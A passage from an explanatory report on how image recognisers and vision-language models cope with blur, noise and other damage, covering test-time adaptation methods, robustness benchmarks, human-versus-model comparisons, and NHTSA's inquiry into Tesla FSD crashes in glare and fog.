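A developer who can't retrain a network may still be able to correct the averages that its batch normalisation layers stored from clean photographs. An average calculated from only a few damaged pictures is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the stored one.

The formula follows from treating the stored average μₛ as if it came from N earlier pictures. If n new pictures have the average μₜ, the average of all N + n is

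μ = (N μₛ + n μₜ) / (N + n).

They blend the variances, the squares of the standard deviations, with the same weights:

σ² = (N σₛ² + n σₜ²) / (N + n).

This second formula is a simplification, because the variance of the combined group would also depend on the distance between the two averages. N is a setting that doesn't depend on the number of training pictures. With N = 0 the network uses only the average and variance of the new pictures, and with a very large N it uses almost only its stored values. For batches of fewer than 32 pictures, Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128.

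In the earlier invented example, a filter that detects eyes had a stored average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. In fog, the actual average fell to 1, the standard deviation to 0.5, and the response to an eye from 4 to 2. The table shows how the layer's output for a foggy eye recovers with N = 8, assuming for simplicity that the average and standard deviation estimated from the new pictures exactly match the foggy values.

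| New pictures | Blended average | Blended standard deviation | Output for the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 72 | 1.1 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Very many | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Real networks need fewer pictures than this suggests. Correcting the averages with a single picture lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. One picture can help because each filter responds at many positions, and all of those responses count towards its average. Without the blending, the corrected network needed about eight pictures just to match the uncorrected one.

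The correction also helped networks that already had robust training.

| ResNet-50 training | No correction | Eight pictures | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

AugMix gained almost as much from the correction as ordinary training did, so the two methods must fix largely different errors. The strongest training method gained less, but its eight-point improvement was still large.

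### Tent

Tent goes a step further and changes some of the network's weights during use. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, start from the observation that confident answers are more often right, and that damage makes a network less confident. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + …],

where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to category c. For two categories, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. For each batch of pictures, Tent works like this:

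1. It replaces the stored averages and standard deviations with those of the batch.
2. The network classifies the pictures and gives its answers.
3. Tent calculates how the average entropy would change with each normalisation layer's learned scale and shift.
4. It moves these slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, ready for the next batch.

Tent updates only the network's scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of its weights. This takes less computation and is more stable than updating all the weights. Tent needs neither labels nor the original training data.

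In these tests on ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 was 50.1% accurate with re-estimated averages, and Tent raised this to 56.0%. A second pass over the pictures after adaptation gave 57.7%. Wang and colleagues compare this with 48.3% for AugMix and 49.8% for adversarial noise training, but neither of those networks was adapted. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, AugMix with corrected averages reached 59.8%. Tent is therefore probably better used in addition to robust training.

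Lowering entropy does not always improve accuracy, because a network that starts out mostly wrong can become more confident in its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on plain handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, its error rate was 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

### Small batches, mixed damage and skewed classes

Both methods work best when a camera sends many pictures of varied subjects, all with the same damage. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies batch normalisation as a main reason why adaptation fails in other conditions. To illustrate the problem, the invented eye filter should output 2 for an eye, whether the picture is clear or foggy.

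| Pictures in the batch | Average | Standard deviation | Clear eye | Foggy eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, varied subjects | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | |
| Foggy, varied subjects | 1.0 | 0.50 | | 2.0 |
| Half clear, half foggy | 1.5 | 0.94 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Foggy, nearly all close-ups of dogs | 1.8 | 0.50 | | 0.4 |

In the mixed batch, the shared average suits neither kind of picture. In the batch of dogs, eyes are so common that the average response to them is high, and the layer subtracts most of the evidence for a dog. Very small batches often cause the same problem because they seldom contain a representative mix of subjects.

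Schneider and colleagues tested adaptation on mixed damage by shuffling all of ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together. Correcting the averages raised accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.1%, compared with a gain of 11.5 points when each corruption came separately. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which calculates averages within each picture, scored 42.7% on the shuffled set without any adaptation. With small batches, adaptation can make a network less accurate than it was before. On a set of satellite pictures taken over many years, *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) found that several methods that adapt a network's internal features fell to nearly random guessing with the smallest batches.

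Replacing batch normalisation with group or layer normalisation removes the faulty averages, but Tent can still make the network collapse, giving every picture the same label. Tent minimises the entropy of the predictions, and the easiest way to reach zero entropy is to predict one label for everything with complete confidence. A batch of varied pictures makes this less likely, but Niu and colleagues saw it happen with severely damaged pictures even when the network used group normalisation. A few uncertain pictures caused very large changes to the weights, and the network soon collapsed. The changes then became tiny, so the network had little chance of recovering.

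Several later methods try to prevent this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two of them, EATA and MEMO. EATA learns only from pictures with low entropy. MEMO makes several altered copies of one picture and lowers the entropy of the average answer, so it doesn't need a batch. Other methods store earlier pictures and draw a balanced selection from them. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes one of these, STAMP, which gives each stored picture its own weight when it lowers the entropy.

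SAR, which *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced, also leaves out high-entropy pictures. For the rest, it looks for weights at which the entropy stays low even after a small change in the weights, so that one misleading picture does less harm. Niu and colleagues later extended it to SAR², which keeps a running average of the network's internal features for each category. It then discourages two warning signs of collapse:

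- Redundancy, when different features rise and fall together and so carry less information.
- Inequity, when the network strongly favours one category for a picture in the middle of all the category averages.

With group normalisation, SAR² scored 21.9 percentage points higher than SAR, an earlier fix, in a test where the network adapted continuously while the mix of categories kept changing. Such a large gain suggests that SAR was still far from stable in these conditions.

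Adaptation suits an inspection camera with a dirty lens much better than a website where strangers upload single photographs. Vision transformers have no stored averages to correct, but software can still adjust the learned scales and shifts in their layer normalisation. For any model, a developer would also need a way to detect collapse, because the network becomes more confident as it gets worse. Some methods check for collapse during use, and others reset the weights at intervals.

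### Cleaning the picture first

Restoration tries to remove the noise or blur from a picture without changing the recogniser. It can help because most classifiers were trained on clean photographs, and a restored picture is closer to those. But the restoration software receives only the damaged picture, so although it can fill in detail using general knowledge of what photographs look like, it can't recover details of the original scene that the damage erased.

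A simple noise filter shows why a cleaner-looking picture may be no easier to classify. The filter that minimises the average squared error keeps a share S²/(S² + N²) of each wave pattern, where S is the amplitude of the true signal and N that of the noise. Applied to the broad and fine waves from the earlier terrier example, it gives these amplitudes:

| | Broad wave | Fine wave |
|---|---|---|
| Signal before | 40 | 4 |
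| Noise before | 8 | 8 |
| Share that the filter keeps | 96% | 20% |
| Signal after | 38.5 | 0.8 |
| Noise after | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Signal divided by noise, before and after | 5 | 0.5 |

The filtered image looks smoother because most of the visible grain was in the fine wave. The signal-to-noise ratio has not changed for either wave, so the coat is fainter but no easier to make out. Filtering may still help a classifier that would be confused by noise in fine detail. It helps little if the classifier has already learned to ignore such noise, and it may hurt if the classifier needs the coat to tell two breeds apart.

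Removing high frequencies makes a picture less sharp, but in the filtering experiment by Yin and colleagues it improved recognition under frosted-glass blur. It made recognition worse under fog, so a restoration step that runs on every picture can help with one kind of damage and do harm with another.

Diffusion models produce more convincing restorations. They learn to remove noise from clean photographs step by step, and software can use them to restore a damaged picture x in two stages. It first adds random noise ε,

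x′ = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε,

with a between 0 and 1, until the noise covers the original damage. The diffusion model then removes the noise and returns a picture that resembles its training photographs. If a is close to 1, much of the damage survives. If it is close to 0, the model has to invent most of the picture. Broad damage such as fog is difficult for this method, because noise strong enough to hide it also hides the outline of the dog.

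The main risk for recognition is the detail that a restoration method invents. A diffusion model might give a blurred Tibetan terrier the sharp, wiry coat of another breed. People may prefer this picture to a smooth one, but it would give the classifier clear evidence for the wrong label. On a receipt, the same process could turn a smeared 6 into a perfect 8. A score for how natural a picture looks can't detect such errors, so developers should judge a restoration method by recognition accuracy and also check it on undamaged pictures.

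Flattening a photographed page carries less of this risk because it mainly moves existing strokes. It also helped the document readers in the tests by Du and colleagues.

### Denoising inside vision-language models

Vision-language models offer another place to practise on damage. In most open models, an image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers for one patch, and a language model then reads these tokens. Ordinary training only checks the final text, so it gives little direct guidance about what the language model should retain from the image. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, add such guidance by damaging the tokens:

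1. Software adds random noise to about 10% of the tokens, mainly those for the most important patches. A token z becomes (1 − τ)z + τε, where ε is the noise and τ is at most 0.15.
2. It replaces another 2%, mainly from less important patches, with a fixed marker that contains no information about the picture.
3. The language model processes the damaged sequence. At its middle layer, a small decoder tries to recover the encoder's clean description of each damaged patch.
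4. Training rewards a close match. It also rewards the model for preserving how similar the patches are to one another and for keeping different patches distinct.

The damage and the decoder are used only in training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed. Noising 20% of the tokens instead of 10% lowered the scores on all 14 tests in that comparison.

Parikh and colleagues then damaged the pictures themselves with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. The model had not been trained directly on any of these. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the highest severity. The score before each arrow is for ordinary training, and the score after it is for latent denoising on the same data. GQA consists of questions about photographs, and the other three tests require reading text or charts.

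| Test | Clean | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 60.2 → 64.6 | 47.3 → 53.7 | 51.1 → 57.9 |
| TextVQA | 81.8 → 83.7 | 34.1 → 36.5 | 33.9 → 35.9 |
| OCRBench | 82.3 → 84.2 | 31.7 → 33.7 | 19.9 → 22.3 |
| ChartQA | 83.0 → 85.4 | 23.4 → 26.1 | 22.7 → 24.6 |

Latent denoising raised every score in the paper's results at this severity, across all eleven tests and all four families of damage. On GQA it also reduced the loss from noise from 12.9 points to 10.9, which makes the model more robust in the stricter sense. For reading, nearly all of the gain was already present on clean pictures. Noise lowered the ordinary model's TextVQA score by 47.7 points and the improved model's by 47.2, and the loss from blur on ChartQA grew slightly, from 60.3 points to 60.8. The method improves this model's reading somewhat, but severe noise and blur still remove most of its ability to read.

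Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. After latent denoising, an older model, LLaVA with a CLIP encoder, scored higher in one test on pictures with severe noise (37.3) than on clean versions of the same pictures (36.2). Both models are also small and well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Encoders hardened against attack

Another way to strengthen a vision-language model is to replace its image encoder with one trained on attacked pictures, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA around encoders trained on a very large scale with attacked pictures and their captions. Earlier hardened encoders had to stay close to the original CLIP so that developers could insert them into a finished model. Malik and colleagues dropped this requirement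 and trained the language model to work with the new encoder. Under strong attacks, their models' accuracy at answering questions about pictures was on average 11.7 percentage points higher than that of models with the earlier encoders. Training an ordinary LLaVA directly on attacks made it worse on both clean and attacked pictures.

These gains are against attacks, and results from image classifiers are a strong reason to test ordinary damage separately. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues that included DeepAugment, a ResNet-50 trained against attacks had an mCE of 94.0, worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, and its clean accuracy was 53.8%. Rusak and colleagues found that such training reduced the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-152, from 49.1% to 4.6% under fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% under reduced contrast, though it slightly improved accuracy under snow and pixelation.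 Large-scale training with captions may avoid some of this harm because it gives the encoder far more varied pictures, but a high score under attack doesn't show that it does.

Malik and colleagues also found that randomly changing a picture just before recognition protected an ordinary model surprisingly well against crafted attacks. These attacks depend on a precise pattern of pixel values, which random changes disrupt. Natural blur has no such pattern, so there is little reason to expect random changes to restore a blurred photograph.

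## Are the newest models robust, or have they seen the damage before?

A model that labels blurred photographs correctly may be able to cope with damage in general, or it may just have trained on many blurred photographs. The difference matters when the damage is of a kind missing from the training set. The question arises with augmentation methods, whose altered pictures can resemble the test corruptions, and with web-scale training, since the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures.

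### People against networks

In 2018, people were still much better than neural networks at recognising distorted images. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve kinds of distortion. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or bottle. Over 82,880 trials, people were more accurate on nearly all the distortions, and their lead was larger for noise, blur and rotation than for low contrast. As the noise got stronger, the networks also gave the same few labels more often, and ResNet-152 eventually labelled almost all the images as bottles.

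The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 directly on distorted pictures. Each one beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the training helped little with others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to a person, yet a network trained on either scored close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions together scored only 11% to 14% on whichever noise the researchers had left out, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

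Three years later the gap between models and people had narrowed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models beat people on most of the sets. The size of the training set mattered most. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did better than a small vision transformer trained on about one million. People again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and the paper notes that they might do better with more time.

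A larger training set also tends to contain more kinds of damage, so these results can't show whether the models became more robust in general or were only trained on more of the test distortions.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Even when the test corruptions are left out of training, a network may have seen something similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on pictures altered in various ways, none with motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Colour changes did not help, but geometric changes such as shifts helped a great deal. The training method laid several altered copies of a picture over one another, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

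To measure such resemblances, they used the features h(x) that an ordinary network computes for picture x just before it chooses a label. The effect of an alteration t is the average change it makes to those features:

f(t) = average over pictures of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. They defined the distance from a training method to a corruption as the smallest gap between the corruption's average effect and the effect of any of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors when their training pictures were closer to the corruption.

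They used the nearest augmentation because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, each training picture had either impulse noise or motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had it. By the same reasoning, a network trained on photographs from the web may become familiar with blur even if only a small share of them are blurred.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They chose the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that both benchmarks would be about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

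| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the dissimilar corruptions. AugMix lowered it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the dissimilar corruptions. The broader methods therefore made the networks more robust in general, but by less than their ImageNet-C scores suggest. Results also varied between corruptions. On one called inverse sparkles, ordinary training gave an error of 76.7%, and no method got below 74.3%.

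Networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation did not show this pattern. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures had error rates of 38.1% and 39.2% on the two benchmarks. Either it learned a more general skill from its large training set, or Instagram contains something close to most of the new corruptions too.

### Removing familiar pictures from the training set

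A more direct test is to remove the familiar pictures from the training data and retrain the model. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) did this for CLIP, which is unusually good at recognising drawings. About 3.1% of the pictures in a standard sketch test had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, but only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of sketches that had no similar picture in LAION and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

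For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then took a 200-million-image version of LAION and removed every picture that was more similar to the sketch than the ImageNet match was. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left CLIP with no closer matches than a network trained on ImageNet would have. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A typical ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on sketches, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

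The retrained CLIP's training data still contained many sketches, including less similar ones of the same objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compared CLIP trained only on natural photographs with CLIP trained on an equally large sample of ordinary web pictures, which include drawings, paintings and other renditions. The version trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions at every size of training set. CLIP evidently needs some examples of a style in its training data, even if it doesn't need a close match for each test picture.

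Both experiments concern drawings and other artistic styles. If blur works the same way, a model would need some blurred photographs in training to recognise a blurred terrier, but those photographs would not have to show terriers. This is a guess, because neither experiment removed blurred or noisy photographs.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach with LAION-C, leaving the training sets alone and inventing damage that web pictures should rarely contain. The benchmark applies six distortions, each at five intensities, to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories:

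- Mosaic: other photographs of similar average colour replace the squares of a grid.
- Vertical lines: short, bent strokes of colour replace the original pixels.
- Glitched: parts of the picture slide sideways and the colour channels separate.
- Luminance checkerboard: the squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker.
- Geometric shapes: 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars cover the picture.
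- Stickers: 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs cover it.

To check that the damage was unfamiliar, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance, which summarises each set of pictures by the average and variation of its features, then measures how far apart the summaries are. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because Mintun and colleagues found that distances between averages predict errors poorly, since a few similar training pictures can be enough to reduce errors. LAION could be far from LAION-C on average and still include some photo mosaics and glitch art.

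Very low scores could also mean that the distortions had made the objects impossible to recognize. Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION, and trained it further on about 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 87.7%, so most of the pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects. Pictures with mosaics and stickers at the highest intensities may be exceptions.

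That 30-point increase is also the better evidence that ViT-H had not already been trained on many similar pictures. If it had, the extra training should have helped much less. The exception is the luminance checkerboard, on which ViT-H scored 88.2% before the extra training.

The researchers tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two more to choose a category. The table compares some of the results. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer, and the last column shows ViT-H after training on the distortions.

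| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | Average person | Best person | Trained ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 65.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 54.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% | 89.8% |
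| Stickers | 7.0% | 36.5% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% | 67.4% |
| Average | 19.9% | 54.1% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% | 87.7% |

EVA-G's average is 12 points above that of the best people, but it led only on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers and was behind the best person on the other three distortions. EVA02-L, a related model, came closer on those three and beat the best person on one of them, vertical lines, with 58.2%. The best human scores come from different people, since each participant saw only two of the distortions.

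The difference between ResNet-50 and EVA-G is good evidence that newer models haven't just become familiar with blur and noise. If they had only learned the corruptions in ImageNet-C, they should have done about as badly as ResNet-50 on damage this strange. We can't tell from this comparison whether the gain comes from size, design or training data, because the models differ in all three.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

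Equal accuracy does not mean that two observers find the same pictures difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare their mistakes. If two observers have accuracies p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If O is the share observed in the experiment, error consistency is

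κ = (O − E) / (1 − E).

A value of 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their mistakes overlap only as much as expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a model each label 80 of 100 foggy photographs correctly. The agreement expected by chance is E = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many photographs they both get wrong.

| Photographs both get wrong | Photographs both get right | O | κ |
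|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Agreement on 68% of the photographs may sound high, but two observers this accurate would reach it by luck.

The 2020 study compared people with sixteen networks trained on ImageNet. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. Their consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, more accurate models made more human-like mistakes on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and blurred pictures. On the other twelve, including noise, contrast and rotation, models were more accurate than people, but their mistakes were no more human-like.

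On LAION-C, consistency between models and people was again low, at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models match or beat people by using a different strategy. However, only one person saw each distorted picture, so the study couldn't measure how consistent people are with each other. If that figure were also about 0.45, the most human-like models would be as consistent with people as people are with each other. The 2021 study is better evidence on this point because several people saw the same pictures.

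### Viewing time, broad categories and background clues

Viewing time is less of a problem in LAION-C than in the earlier studies, since 2.5 seconds is long enough to look around a picture. Still, people would take longer over an important decision, and they practised on other distortions so that the test ones would be unfamiliar. Unlimited time could raise their scores, as it did for turned objects in the study by Ollikka and colleagues.

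The categories are also very broad. A Tibetan terrier counts as a dog, and a model that can tell a distorted dog from a distorted boat may be unable to tell two breeds apart. Using only sixteen categories makes the test practical for people, who could hardly memorise ImageNet's 1,000 labels, but the scores are a poor guide to performance on tasks that depend on fine detail.

The background is a more serious concern. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, but a model might still choose "boat" because some water is visible between them. Li and colleagues think the models probably use such clues, though they did not measure how much. Using the background is sensible when it is a reliable guide, and people do it too, but it would fail for a boat in a car park. The high scores on stickers and shapes are therefore weak evidence that a model recognises the hidden object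 itself. This matters less for the checkerboard, which covers nothing.

The stickers and shapes are also harder for people than most real occlusion. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, people with unlimited time easily beat the networks at recognising vehicles behind pasted objects. Those objects covered less, and they came in a few large pieces instead of hundreds of small ones.

### Ordinary damage and vision-language models

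GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did reasonably well on LAION-C, but vision-language models still have trouble with more ordinary damage. *R-Bench* (2024) found them unstable on distorted pictures and well behind human vision. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) also reports considerable problems with corrupted images.

The most detailed recent results come from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested 11 models with open weights on 49 kinds of damage, most of them at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine of the models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the models could often guess the answer from the text alone, so the researchers measured what share of the picture's benefit each kind of damage removed:

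100 × (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture).

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of the questions correctly with clean pictures and 42.0% without pictures. The worst damage lowered its score by 30.2 points, which is 63% of the 48.2 points it gained from clean pictures. The last column of the table shows the average of this share over all 133 settings.

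| Model | Clean accuracy | No picture | Largest loss, in points | Average benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 42.0% | 30.2 | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 43.0% | 29.4 | 3.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 41.4% | 30.5 | 7.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 42.1% | 29.4 | 6.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 40.0% | 33.9 | 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3% | 41.2% | 32.1 | 6.4% |

Most of the damage lowered accuracy only slightly, but a few settings caused very large losses. The worst were an upsampling operation, which leaves resizing artefacts, and elastic stretching. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad a picture looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. However, different corruptions have no common severity scale, so the comparison between "mild"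 blur and "severe" darkening is only rough.

This pattern is consistent with familiarity mattering, because dark and compressed photographs are common on the web and stretched ones are rare, but stretching may also be harder for other reasons. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest severity, and inverting the colours lowered the score by 10.1 points. Some of those losses may not be real errors, because turning a picture upside down can change the right answer to a question about what is on top, and inverting its colours can change the answer to one about colour.

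Size made no consistent difference. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 3.9% of the picture's benefit on average, less than the 8B version or the much larger InternVL3.5-14B. The later conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* extends the test to 15 models and reaches the same general conclusion, that the models are good at meaning but handle spatial changes poorly.

Developers often compress models to run them on phones and other small devices, which could make them more fragile. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2 on 100 pictures that both had interpreted correctly. After a mild blur, each was still right on 97. The uncompressed Qwen model scored 97% both before and after the blur, which the paper takes as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive. The three-picture drop is not good evidence of that, because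 the test used only pictures the compressed model had already got right. Its score could only stay the same or fall, while the uncompressed model's score could also rise.

The same paper cites MMRobustBench, a 2024 benchmark with 14 corruptions and seven sets of questions, as showing only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. The reference has no identifying number and the benchmark's existence is unconfirmed, so this result deserves little weight.

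The models in these tests are mostly small or several generations old. On PureDocBench, newer and larger models also read real captures less accurately, on average, than clean pages. They did so even though they had probably trained on many photographs of paper and screens, which are common on the web.

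## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

In a benchmark, researchers choose how to damage the images and know the right answer for each one. In daily use, nobody checks most of a recogniser's answers, and mistakes come to light mainly through crashes, complaints and lawsuits. Two failures can cause such an event. The recogniser may misread the image or miss something in it, and the system may also fail to detect that the image is too poor to trust. A driver or police officer can often make up for the first failure, but only if the system warns them in time.

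### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. It uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, then added a degradation detection system that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona highway. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash* reports that she had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around an earlier accident, in which sun glare had impaired the drivers' vision. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y.

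In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the document that opened the inquiry, lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of glare, fog, dust or similar conditions with FSD switched on. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, with a second filing of the same name (2026).

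| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Latest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged fault | Failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver |

The last row shows that NHTSA changed what it is investigating. The alleged fault first covered almost anything the car might do wrong in fog, but the second version concerns the system's ability to detect when its view is poor.

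The crashes involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA reports in its closing summary of the first stage (2026) that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert can be almost as bad as none. At 65 miles per hour a car travels 29 metres a second, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers about 44 metres before braking. A driver watching the road may have noticed the fog already, but one who trusts the system may need longer than 1.5 seconds.

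### The update and Tesla's defence

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned that even the updated system might fail to warn drivers properly.

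Tesla generally holds that the driver remains responsible. At a briefing in April 2024, it emphasised that its instructions tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in full control, according to an email attached to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). NHTSA replied that Tesla's social media posts conflicted with this message. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists later examples, including one in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to somebody who had said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

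Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Outsiders can't check this, because Tesla asked NHTSA in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) to keep its presentation on the subject secret. The agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that another of Tesla's answers has no public version. Even if this way of processing the sensor's signal works as described, it may help less with fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

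The July 2026 request contains 24 questions, several of which concern whether the system can detect when its own visibility is poor. NHTSA asks how often two versions of the visibility detector correctly flagged poor conditions, missed them, raised a false alarm or correctly raised none. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction, alert the driver and disengage.

One question concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another is whether changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real problems. A detector that reacts to every patch of mist would annoy drivers, who might then ignore it. The document readers that left legible prescription fields empty were similarly overcautious.

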